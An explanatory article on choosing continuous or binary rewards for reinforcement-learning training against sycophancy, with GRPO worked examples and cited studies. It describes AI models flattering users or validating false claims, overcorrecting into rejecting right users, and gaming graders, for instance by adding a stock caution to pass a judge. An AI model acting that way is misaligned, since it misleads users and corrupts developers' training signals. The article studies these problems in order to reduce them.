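# Continuous and binary rewards for training graded traits such as sycophancy

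## How a score changes a model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Large language models are the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies that build them use reinforcement learning late in training, when a model can already write fluently, to improve its mathematics, code or manner with users. The method can also strengthen unintended habits such as sycophancy, which roughly means agreeing with users or flattering them when they need to hear something else.

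A training score can be a yes or no, a mark on a short scale, or any number in a range. A yes or no seems natural for a sum with one right answer. It suits sycophancy less well, because replies can be sycophantic to different degrees. If a slightly sycophantic reply and a very sycophantic one get the same score, training doesn't favour the milder one.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the "policy". *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a language model that takes in a prompt and produces a probability distribution over outputs. If the policy is given the same question many times, it will produce many different replies, some often and some rarely, and training changes how often it produces each one.

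A common algorithm for doing so is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round goes like this:

1. The training program picks a prompt.
2. The model writes several responses to it, which together form a group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; other projects use as few as eight.
3. A grader gives each response a number, the reward.
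4. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average and so computes the response's advantage, which is positive for an above-average response and negative for a below-average one.
5. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so that responses with a positive advantage become likelier and responses with a negative advantage become rarer. The next round starts from the slightly changed model.

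Earlier methods needed a second neural network, often as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and lets the group average do its job. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread. Suppose four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every score lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update pushes two responses up and two down, all with equal force.

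A correct response gets a larger advantage when successes are rare. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the general formula for rewards of 0 and 1. If a share p of the group is correct, each correct response has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each wrong one has −√(p/(1−p)). With one success in four, the correct response gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Some software divides by G−1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation, which would turn the ±1 above into about ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. If all four responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

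The algorithm keeps each update small by capping the credit it gives for changing a response's probability in one step and by penalising the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. In the standard version, every word in a response receives the same advantage. If a reply has four sound paragraphs and one flattering sentence, training therefore makes the whole reply more or less likely, and it can isolate the sentence at fault only through comparisons across many such replies.

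Since the model writes the responses itself, training mostly changes how often it does things it already does occasionally. *DeepSeekMath* reports that training made the right answer more likely to win a majority vote among the model's samples, but no more likely to appear at least once. This suggests that a model that never corrects a certain kind of user would give the grader very little to reward.

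### Three kinds of reward, three kinds of grader

A binary reward has two values. For example, in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a checking program gives 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

An ordinal reward has a few ordered levels. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026), which trains a model to fix faulty software, gives 0.5 to a repair that runs but does not fully solve the problem. A binary reward on the same task would give that repair a 0, the same as a repair that fails completely.

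A continuous reward can take any value in a range. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about this kind of training, gives the example of a model that has to mark out a region. The reward can be the area where its region overlaps the correct one, divided by the total area that the two cover.

GRPO calculates advantages from the numerical values of the scores, so it treats ordinal rewards as if they were continuous. A designer who assigns numbers only to rank responses therefore also sets the distances between them, perhaps without noticing. For example, a grader might rank three responses low, middle and high. If these levels are scored 0, 1 and 2, the middle response has an advantage of zero, and the update makes it neither more nor less likely. If they are scored 0, 1 and 10, the ranking is the same, but the middle response has an advantage of about −0.59, and the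 update makes it less likely. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows by the same factor.

Graders also come in three kinds. In practice, the choice of grader is separate from the choice of reward, so a program can return a decimal score and a neural network can return a yes or no.

A program can score an answer by checking whether it exactly matches a reference or by measuring how many words the two share. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) tried both on the same question-answering task. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the model answers "Curie", exact match gives 0 and the word-overlap score, F1, gives about 0.67. F1 combines the share of the model's words that are correct (all of them) with the share of the reference's words that the model found (half).

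A reward model is a neural network that learns to score responses, usually from data in which people picked the better of two responses. In the most common design, the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring response is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the gap between the two scores (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026). Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. The raw score is continuous, but a designer can divide it into levels by setting thresholds, as *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) does, or make it binary with a single threshold. Conversely, DeepSeek trained the reward model in *DeepSeekMath* on right-or-wrong judgements and then used its graded scores.

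The last kind of grader is a language model that follows a rubric, a written description of what a good response looks like. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study of sycophancy from Meta, had such a grader give whole marks from 1 to 5 during training and rescaled them to between 0 and 1, so the reward had five levels. The same grader could instead answer yes or no. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) blends a rubric score with a measure of how well a search system performs, which produces a continuous reward.

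For sycophancy, the program is usually the least useful of the three. It can catch a model that accepts a user's wrong answer to a sum, but it can't judge whether praise for a business plan went too far. That leaves reward models and rubric-following language models, which may themselves favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a proper verifier favours agreement, somebody has specified it wrongly, whereas a reward model that does so may accurately reflect what the raters liked.

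### Why sycophancy comes in degrees

Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, a preference or a self-assessment "when the context calls for correction, qualification, or resistance". Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a false belief. The user can imply the belief without stating it, for example by asking why so-called experts lie about climate change. Shapira and colleagues write A(x, y) for how strongly a response y endorses the position in a prompt x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and define a policy's sycophancy as the average of A over prompts whose position is false.

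A scale from 0 to 1 does not specify which responses earn the intermediate scores. The Meta study describes seven types of response and scores them from 0 to 6. One of its examples of an unsupported claim is that turmeric cures arthritis. The response types in the table come from the study, and the replies are illustrations.

| Score | Response type | What a reply to the turmeric claim might do |
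|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong Challenge | State plainly that the evidence does not support the claim |
| 1 | Soft Challenge | Sympathise with the user, then mention that the evidence is thin |
| 2 | Clarifying Questions | Ask what the user has read or tried |
| 3 | Neutral | Describe turmeric without taking a side |
| 4 | Omission | Answer a question about doses and leave out the lack of evidence |
| 5 | Implicit Validation | Draw up a treatment plan that assumes turmeric works |
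| 6 | Explicit Validation | Tell the user that they are right |

The upper half of the scale includes replies that never say "I agree". In one of the study's examples, a user has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. The sycophantic reply mentions various theories and calls the picture "complex and still debated". It doesn't endorse the claim outright, but it leaves the user believing that a settled question is open, and the study classes it as implicit agreement.

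The scale measures agreement, which is often the right response. A model scores 6 for confirming that the Earth orbits the Sun, and also for confirming the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. To separate the two cases, the study labels each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. It then combines the label with the response type to produce a yes/no flag for inappropriate agreement. "My boss yelled at me today" is unverifiable, but a model has no reason to dispute it. By contrast, the study treats a user's belief that large groups of people are coordinating against them as distorted, and going along with it counts as a failure. Strongly challenging a valid claim also counts as a failure, which the study records separately as inappropriate pushback.

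Simply rewarding low scores on the sycophancy scale would train a model to argue with users who are right. The grader therefore needs some information about the user's claim as well as the model's reply.

The scale and the flag can give very different results on the same human preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which paid workers chose the more helpful of two replies. The chosen reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. On the flag for inappropriate agreement, the gap was only 2.3 points. This is partly because a yes/no flag produces more ties than a seven-point scale. But the workers' preference for agreement was also stronger for valid factual claims (14.5 points) than for invalid moral ones (3.4 points). The pattern was worse in votes by users of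 Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, where the gap was 23.4 points for invalid moral claims and 14.2 points for valid factual ones.

The degrees of agreement seem to be real but hard to measure finely. On the flag, the study's language-model grader matched the majority of three human annotators on 275 of 299 responses. In all 24 disagreements, the grader saw inappropriate agreement where the humans did not. In a second test, on 99 other examples, its errors clustered between neighbouring types, such as implicit and explicit validation, or neutral replies and clarifying questions. The researchers also had three language models grade the same 14,201 pairs and measured agreement between them with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.52 on the flag and from 0.29 to 0.41 on which of two responses was the more agreeable.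 Much of the disagreement came from pairs that one grader called a tie and another did not. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, since the second question has three possible answers.

### Which score to use

Researchers disagree about which kind of reward suits a graded trait such as sycophancy. Some favour continuous rewards, arguing that a model learns more when the score shows which of two imperfect responses is better, and that a binary reward hides this. Others argue that a binary reward is enough where a check can settle whether a response is acceptable, and that partial credit mainly gives the model something to exploit. A third group favours a few levels. They accept that quality comes in degrees but think small differences in a grader's scores are often noise, so a reward should have only as many levels as the grader can reliably tell apart.

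## The case for continuous scores: a yes-or-no reward hides degrees

The case for continuous rewards is strongest for a model that badly needs the training. Such a model may almost never give a reply that deserves a yes, even though some of its bad replies are much better than others.

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) compares a binary reward to two flat plateaus with a cliff between them, and a continuous reward to a ramp. Two replies on the same plateau earn the same reward even if one is slightly better, so training has no direction to follow. A continuous reward rises with every small improvement.

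### Eight replies to a false claim

Suppose a user with a cold wrongly claims that antibiotics cure colds and asks how to take the pills left over from last winter. The model writes eight replies, and a grader scores them 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2 on the seven-level agreement scale.

A strict binary reward gives 1 to replies that challenge the claim (levels 0 and 1) and 0 to the rest. All eight replies get 0, so their average is 0, every advantage is 0, and the prompt doesn't change the model.

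A simple graded reward is 1 − level/6, which gives 1 for a strong challenge and 0 for explicit validation. (With seven possible values it is strictly an ordinal reward, but GRPO handles it as a continuous one.) The mean of the eight rewards is

$$\frac{0 + 0 + \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{2}{6} + \tfrac{2}{6} + \tfrac{3}{6} + \tfrac{4}{6}}{8} = \frac{13}{48} \approx 0.27$$

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from that mean:

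$$\sqrt{\frac{2(0.271)^2 + 2(0.104)^2 + 2(0.063)^2 + (0.229)^2 + (0.396)^2}{8}} \approx 0.22$$

Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages.

| Level | Replies | What the reply does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | Tells the user that antibiotics will clear up the cold | 0 | −1.23 |
| 5 | 2 | Works out a schedule for the leftover pills | 0.17 | −0.47 |
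| 4 | 2 | Explains whether to take them with food, and leaves out that they won't help | 0.33 | +0.28 |
| 3 | 1 | Describes antibiotics in general without taking a side | 0.50 | +1.04 |
| 2 | 1 | Asks how long the user has been ill | 0.67 | +1.80 |

None of the eight replies corrects the user, but the update now makes the reply that asks a question more likely and the outright endorsements less likely.

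### What a threshold leaves out

Groups like this one occur in practice. Verma saw the reward in one training run stay at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model failed the task every time, so all the responses in each group got the same score. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) uses GRPO to train models against sycophancy. It notes that a model learns little from a group whose responses are all sycophantic or all correct, and it screens its training examples partly for this reason.

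Partial credit helps such runs only if the failed attempts differ in quality, and Verma's remedy for the 156 dead steps was an easier task. A binary reward can still give an occasional training signal. If the model corrects this kind of user once in a hundred replies, a group of eight will contain a correction about 8% of the time, and a larger group more often. The argument for the continuous reward is that it can also use the other 92% of groups.

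Training on the graded reward may also make corrections more common. After some training, the model's replies to the same user might fall at levels 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1. The level 1 reply now passes the strict threshold, so even the binary reward would produce an update. But a model might never reach level 1. It could settle into asking every user how long they have been ill, and once all its replies are at level 2, they all get the same graded reward too, so that reward no longer produces an update.

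Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CoRPO* that a failed response should never get a positive advantage when there is an objective standard of failure. In the example, the two replies at level 4 fail the user, who will go on to take pills that don't work, but training makes those replies more likely because their rewards are above the group's average. Garg and colleagues instead compare each reward with the group's average or the lowest acceptable reward, whichever is higher. If level 1 is the worst acceptable level, the comparison point rises from 0.27 to 0.83. Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantages of the failed replies then range from −0.83 at level 6 to −0.17 at level 2.

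This rule makes every reply less likely, but it pushes five times as hard against outright endorsement as against the clarifying question. The fix therefore depends on a graded score, and it answers the complaint while preserving degrees. Garg and colleagues tested it by training models to grade mathematics or code solutions on a four-value scale, and found that the models did better outside the subject they had trained on. The fix is harder to apply to sycophancy because it needs an agreed line between failure and success, which is easier to draw for code than for tact.

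A designer who wants to keep a binary reward could instead let neutral replies and clarifying questions pass. Two of the eight replies now score 1 and six score 0, which gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, so the model can learn from the prompt again. But once the model reliably describes antibiotics without taking a side, every reply scores 1 and the model stops learning from the prompt, even though it still doesn't correct the user's mistake. The graded reward still gives a gentle correction a higher score (0.83) than a neutral reply (0.50). Bhattacharjee and colleagues keep an ordinal score alongside their yes/no flag for a similar reason. Two responses may both avoid inappropriate agreement but differ in how far they lean towards the user.

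The designer could raise the threshold again as the model improves, but would have to watch the run and choose when to do it, which amounts to building a graded scale by hand. On a seven-level scale from 0 to 6, the threshold can be placed at any of six steps, and each placement gives a different binary reward. The continuous reward 1 − level/6 is the average of these six. For example, a reply at level 2 passes four of the six thresholds and scores 4/6.

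The lenient threshold also treats all failures alike. The reply that leaves out a key fact and the reply that tells the user to go ahead both get −0.58. A model's reward would therefore stay the same if it moved from endorsing such plans to merely staying quiet about their flaws, or the reverse. This matters more when developers train on several rewards at once. If one of them rewards pleasing the user, a reply that has already failed the sycophancy check can become more flattering without any further penalty, whereas a graded penalty would keep growing.

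OpenAI appears to have used a graded score to train GPT-5 against sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive: Basic Facts, Benchmarks and the Model Card* quotes a passage from the GPT-5 system card in which the company describes scoring each response for its level of sycophancy and using that score as a reward. The passage does not give the number of values the score could take.

### Continuous scores from yes-or-no comparisons

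A continuous score doesn't need a rubric with levels. A reward model can learn the score from people who only pick the better of two replies, which Razin and colleagues call the typical approach in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the Bradley-Terry model described earlier, if two replies' scores differ by d, the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring reply is 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

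Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it minimises −log P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the person's choice. If the two replies have equal scores, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply scores 2 points higher, P rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

The scores don't drift apart forever, because people disagree. Suppose 73% of raters prefer a and 27% prefer b. Each vote for a widens the gap between their scores and each vote for b narrows it, with a larger change when the model gave that vote a lower probability. The gap settles at about 1, where the model predicts that a wins 73% of the time. If b beats a third reply c by the same margin, c ends up about 2 below a, and the model predicts that a beats c 88% of the time, even if nobody compared the two. Many binary votes thus produce a continuous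 scale. Shapira and colleagues place the method in a wider family called random utility models, which treat each choice as a noisy reading of an underlying value.

The comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every reply to a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged. This doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. But a binary reward needs a pass mark, and somebody has to choose it because the comparisons don't determine it. Supporters of continuous rewards can fairly say that this kind of grader already provides degrees, and that a binary reward adds an assumption by setting a threshold.

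The learned gap between two replies' scores reflects how consistently people prefer one reply, not how much better it is. If nearly every rater slightly prefers the reply with one fewer compliment, the model learns a large gap even though the difference is small.

Raters may also prefer sycophantic replies. In the HH-RLHF comparisons, workers chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one. A Bradley-Terry model fitted only to the overall percentages, ignoring ties, would score the more agreeable reply about 0.35 higher. Some of that preference is harmless, because many of those users were right. But a continuous reward that measures general appeal could still train sycophancy into a model. Training against sycophancy would require raters to judge which reply is more sycophantic, with the facts in front of them.

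### How far apart are the levels?

The reward 1 − level/6 gives every step on the scale the same weight, one sixth of a point, although nobody has measured whether the steps matter equally. The seven response types have an order, but the step from omission to neutrality may matter far more than the step from explicit to implicit validation.

As with the low, middle and high scores earlier, changing the spacing between scores can reverse part of the update even if their order stays the same. Suppose a designer thinks that hiding a key fact is almost as bad as endorsing the claim, and scores levels 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 as 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7. The two level-4 replies now have an advantage of −0.38 instead of +0.28, so training makes them less likely rather than more likely.

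A binary reward has the same problem, because it also sets a spacing between levels. With the strict threshold, the reward changes only between level 2 and level 1 and stays the same across the other five steps. Equal spacing is probably wrong, but it is unlikely to be more wrong than that. A wrong spacing also does limited damage. As long as the spacing preserves the order of the levels and gives the best and worst replies in a group different scores, the best reply has a positive advantage and the worst has a negative one. The designer's guess can change the sign of the advantage only for the replies in between.

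GRPO also distorts rewards when it divides by their standard deviation. If seven replies are at level 1 and one is at level 0, the best reply gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if the other seven were at level 6. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, shows that this scaling is harmless for rewards of 0 and 1 but can magnify tiny differences between fractional ones, although it describes the result as a worst case. This gives some support to the case for fewer levels, since some of those tiny differences will be grading errors.

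### When the user is right

So far the graded reward has always favoured less agreement. Now suppose a different user correctly writes that antibiotics don't cure colds and says they won't take their old pills. The model again writes eight replies at levels 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, and the reward, 1 − level/6, gives them the same advantages as before. The two level-6 replies, which tell the user they are right, get −1.23. The level-2 reply, which withholds an answer and asks how long the user has been ill, gets +1.80. Over many prompts like this, the model would learn to withhold agreement from users who are right, and eventually to contradict them.

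The remedy is to measure distance from the reply that the situation calls for:

$$\text{reward} = 1 - \frac{|\text{level} - \text{warranted level}|}{6}$$

For the false claim, the warranted level is 0, and the formula reduces to the original one. For the true claim, it is 6, which gives the eight rewards a mean of 0.73 and leaves their standard deviation unchanged. Every advantage changes sign, so plain agreement gets +1.23 and the evasive question gets −1.80.

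In the Meta study, too, the ideal response depends on the claim's validity. An invalid claim calls for a respectful correction, and a contested one, such as the claim that remote work is more productive, calls for a balanced account. If the warranted level for the remote work claim is 3, the neutral reply in our group gets +1.64, outright endorsement gets −1.39, and a flat contradiction would score as low as the endorsement.

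The formula penalizes errors of the same size equally in both directions, but sometimes one direction should be penalized more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues rate each claim low, medium or high on two harms: the harm of wrongly agreeing and the harm of wrongly pushing back. Encouraging someone to take a dangerous remedy and discouraging someone from a correct medical decision can both rate high. A designer could use ratings like these to make the penalty grow faster in one direction than the other.

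All of this depends on the grader correctly judging who is right. If it mistakes a true claim for a false one, it rewards pushback and penalises agreement when it should do the opposite. On 99 held-out examples, the Meta grader matched the experts' yes/no verdict on inappropriate agreement 92 times. When it also had to say whether a faulty reply erred towards agreement or pushback, it matched them 88 times. A binary reward for appropriate replies needs the same judgement about the claim, so this problem isn't specific to continuous scores.

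Models trained to disagree with mistaken users can overcorrect and reject correct suggestions too. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this with 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly, adding a hesitant user who suggested the correct answer. After fine-tuning on examples of disagreeing with mistaken users, Llama 2 accepted the correction only 35.2% of the time, Mistral 27.4% and Qwen 46.7%. With no such training and only an instruction to think step by step, they accepted it 75.2%, 60.9% and 73.3% of the time, respectively.

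In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguished dropping a correct answer because the user objects without evidence from dropping a wrong answer because of new evidence. They trained four models to resist the first kind of change using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 gave in to objections without evidence 32.9 percentage points less often after training. But it also corrected itself less often when shown evidence, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 points when the user presented it as their own view.

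For three of the four models, the same trade-off appeared on three of the four datasets. The fourth model, Qwen3, didn't become more resistant to pressure at all. In one exception, Llama 3.1 improved on both counts on questions about obscure people and things.

Neither study isolated the effect of the type of reward. The first came closer because it also compared two ways of training models by reinforcement learning. Models trained using GRPO with a reward for the final outcome alone accepted between 35.9% and 50.2% of the valid corrections. Models trained using the researchers' own method, which adds a graded reward for progress at each reasoning step, accepted between 64.8% and 79.6%. This favours the graded reward, but the researchers' method also used reasoning paths found by a special search procedure, so the gap may have other causes.

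The models that overcorrected after fine-tuning learned by imitation in the first study and from pairs in the second, so the most likely cause is one-sided training material, which would cause trouble under any kind of score. However, a continuous reward may make a one-sided target more dangerous, because the property that keeps a model improving past a threshold also keeps it moving in the wrong direction. A binary reward for not endorsing the user's claim stops changing the model once it no longer endorses claims. A reward of 1 − level/6 keeps favouring stronger disagreement down to level 0, whether or not the user is right.

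To keep the model from learning to disagree every time, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used balanced training pairs. It built them from trivia questions in which the user sometimes proposes a wrong answer and sometimes the right one, and rewarded disagreement in the first case and agreement in the second. Balance may not be enough, though. When Ma and colleagues trained on both kinds of example together, the models still failed to improve on both counts in seven of the sixteen combinations of model and dataset. They found that the two behaviours rely on many of the same internal components, which may explain why it is hard to change one alone.

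The test also needs prompts in which the user is right. SycoDrift, the set of 3,298 prompts that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built to measure sycophancy, contains no claims labelled valid. A model that learned to contradict every user could therefore score very well on SycoDrift's flag for inappropriate agreement.

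## The case for binary rewards: when a check is enough

The case for binary rewards starts from the fact that training changes how often the model writes each reply. A binary reward gives each reply one of only two scores, but the frequency of a reply can rise by any amount, however small.

### A yes or no has a smooth average

Suppose a model corrects the user who believes that antibiotics cure colds in 30 of every 100 replies. Each reply scores 0 or 1, but the average score is 0.30. A slight change to the model's weights might raise the share to 31 in 100, and the average then rises to 0.31. If p is the probability of a passing reply,

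$$\text{average reward} = 1 \cdot p + 0 \cdot (1 - p) = p$$

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that ordinary reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward follows the slope of the pass rate, p, with respect to the model's weights. In a toy model with a single weight w and p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), that slope is p(1 − p). At a pass rate of 30%, the slope is 0.21, so raising w by 0.1 lifts the pass rate to about 32%. The slope is zero only when the model always fails or always passes.

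Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out where GRPO ends up if it repeats this process. Let p₀ be the starting model's success probability on a prompt, p the current one, and β the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Leaving out a small stabilising constant, the success probability after the next round is

$$p_{\text{next}} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\, e^{-1/\left(\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)}}$$

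With p₀ = 0.2 and β = 1, the model's success rate rises from 20% to about 75% in the first round and settles near 68% in later rounds. Mroueh proves that any resting point of this formula lies above p₀, provided that p₀ is neither 0 nor 1. The proof ignores GRPO's cap on update size and assumes that each round finds the best possible policy, so real runs move more slowly. Mroueh also trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using only the correctness of the answer as the reward. The model's average success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%.

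The average of a binary reward is also easier to interpret. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues point out in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that two policies can have the same average continuous reward but very different chances of an excellent response. With the reward 1 − level/6, a model that always describes antibiotics neutrally averages 0.5, and so does a model that firmly corrects half its users and tells the other half to take the pills. The average of a binary reward determines the whole distribution of scores, so a developer who mainly wants to know how many users get bad advice can read this off the training curve.

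### How often, not how strongly

What a binary reward does to the mix of replies follows from a standard result that Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use as their baseline. If training balances the reward r against the drift penalty perfectly, each response's new probability is proportional to

$$\text{old probability} \times e^{r/\beta}$$

Every passing reply gets the same multiplier and failing replies get none, so Li and colleagues describe the process as a filter. The table shows this filter applied to an invented mix of four replies about antibiotics, where levels 0 and 1 pass and the multiplier is 10.

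| Level | What the reply does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | States plainly that antibiotics don't cure colds | 10% | 27% |
| 1 | Sympathises, then mentions that they won't help | 20% | 54% |
| 4 | Explains whether to take them with food | 30% | 8% |
| 6 | Tells the user that they will clear up the cold | 40% | 11% |

Corrections rise from 30% of replies to 81%, and the average level falls from 3.8 to 1.5. But the remaining failures are as severe as before, with outright endorsements still making up four sevenths of them. A defender of binary rewards could fairly say that severity hardly matters at a failure rate of one in a thousand, but that defense is weaker at the rate here, which is about one in five.

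Real training departs from the ideal filter. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that without the drift penalty, every policy that always passes gets the same perfect score, including one that repeats a single stock answer. With a weak penalty, he argues, training tends to collapse onto a few passing responses, because a real model usually can't reproduce the filtered mix exactly. Li and colleagues also derive that the more common of two equally rewarded responses tends to grow faster. In the example, the soft correction would increase its lead over the plain one only because it started out twice as common.

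### Four conditions

Together, these results suggest that a binary reward is enough when four things are true:

1. The outcome has two values that matter.
2. The checker is reliable.
3. The current model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.
4. Differences among passing responses have no value, and neither do differences among failing ones.

Verma generally recommends continuous rewards but accepts a binary one when a task is truly pass/fail and the model already succeeds sometimes. Mroueh's experiment illustrates the second condition, as the model barely improved on questions it initially never answered correctly. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes giving rare successes more weight, but the model still learns nothing from a prompt when every sampled response fails.

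The last condition is easy to overlook. *Discretizing Reward Models* gives the example prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several equally good answers because the tournament has singles and doubles events. A score that ranked the women's champion above the men's would teach the model an unwanted preference. A binary reward avoids this by giving every correct answer the same score.

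### Mathematics and code

The standard example of training with checks is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3*, the report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name in November 2024. Its method replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise.

A month later, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reported that DeepSeek used rules wherever they could settle a question, such as a maths problem with one answer or code that had to pass test cases. For creative writing and other questions without a definite answer, it used a reward model. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported training a model to reason with rule-based rewards alone. The model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find and check it. DeepSeek gave equal weight to a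 second reward for following the format. It avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large training runs. But according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek brought preference-based reward models back in a later stage to train helpfulness and safety.

*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) still describes a binary mark for correctness as the typical reward in GRPO and related methods. Verma's 2026 guide lists answer matching for mathematics and test suites for code, but it uses a continuous overlap score for locating an object in an image, because a program can measure how close an attempt came. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) treats binary correctness as natural where exact checks exist, but too coarse when a response can meet some requirements and miss others.

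Mathematics fits the four conditions well. An answer close to the right one is usually still wrong, and two correct solutions are often equally acceptable. The reliability of the check is less certain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, claims that a deterministic check can fail only by passing an incorrect answer, but this can happen in many ways. A program can pass a weak set of tests and still be broken, and Verma warns that models can game a reward even when a program computes it.

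The harm from an unreliable checker depends on the pattern of its errors. Suppose it passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones, at random. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so right answers still earn more, but the gap is 0.7 instead of 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) proves this relation in general and proposes corrections for the distorted updates. Li and colleagues cite one study in which error rates of up to 20% lowered validation reward by less than a point, and another in which systematic errors caused delays, plateaus or collapse.

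Their own experiment shows why the pattern of a checker's errors matters. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, wrong answers fell from 12.8% of the rewarded responses to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0% and accuracy at 84.0%. The checker accepted the same number of wrong answers in both cases, but the problems share the model's weights, so training makes a wrong answer less likely on every problem if the checker rejects it on most of them. Training doesn't suppress a wrong answer that the checker accepts on every problem. The rise from 12.8% to 16.0% was within the margin of error, but with larger training steps the shared wrong answer clearly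 took over.

The equivalent for sycophancy would be a judge that passes any reply containing a stock caution such as "it's always worth asking a doctor". The phrase fits almost any conversation, so the model could learn to add it to advice that is as sycophantic as before.

### Sycophancy that a program can check

Some sycophancy nearly meets the conditions. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) measures it by adding a user's preference for a wrong option to multiple-choice questions, as in "I like answer A", and counting how often the model picks that option. In a related test, the user objects after the model answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the question "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. When models change their answers that often, training with a binary reward has plenty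 of successes and failures to compare.

A designer could turn this into a reward by comparing the answer the model gives after the user objects with the answer key. The model scores 0 if it abandons a right answer and 1 if it accepts a valid correction to a wrong one. This rule penalises both caving in and the overcorrection described earlier.

The answer key can be wrong, too. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) checked the labels of 144 trivia questions from an existing sycophancy test against web sources and confirmed only 129.

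A subtler problem is that a yes/no check cannot separate how far a user's claim moves the model from how firmly the model held its answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) separates the two. Suppose an objection cuts the odds of the right answer tenfold in two models. If the first was 95% likely to answer correctly, it drops to 66% and usually keeps its answer. If the second was 60% likely, it drops to 13% and usually gives in. A yes/no check makes the second look far more sycophantic, even though the objection moved both equally. The paper argues that the later stages of training change firmness far more than susceptibility. A binary reward could therefore improve its score by making the model surer of its answers to trivia questions, while the model might remain just as easy to sway on questions where it is unsure.

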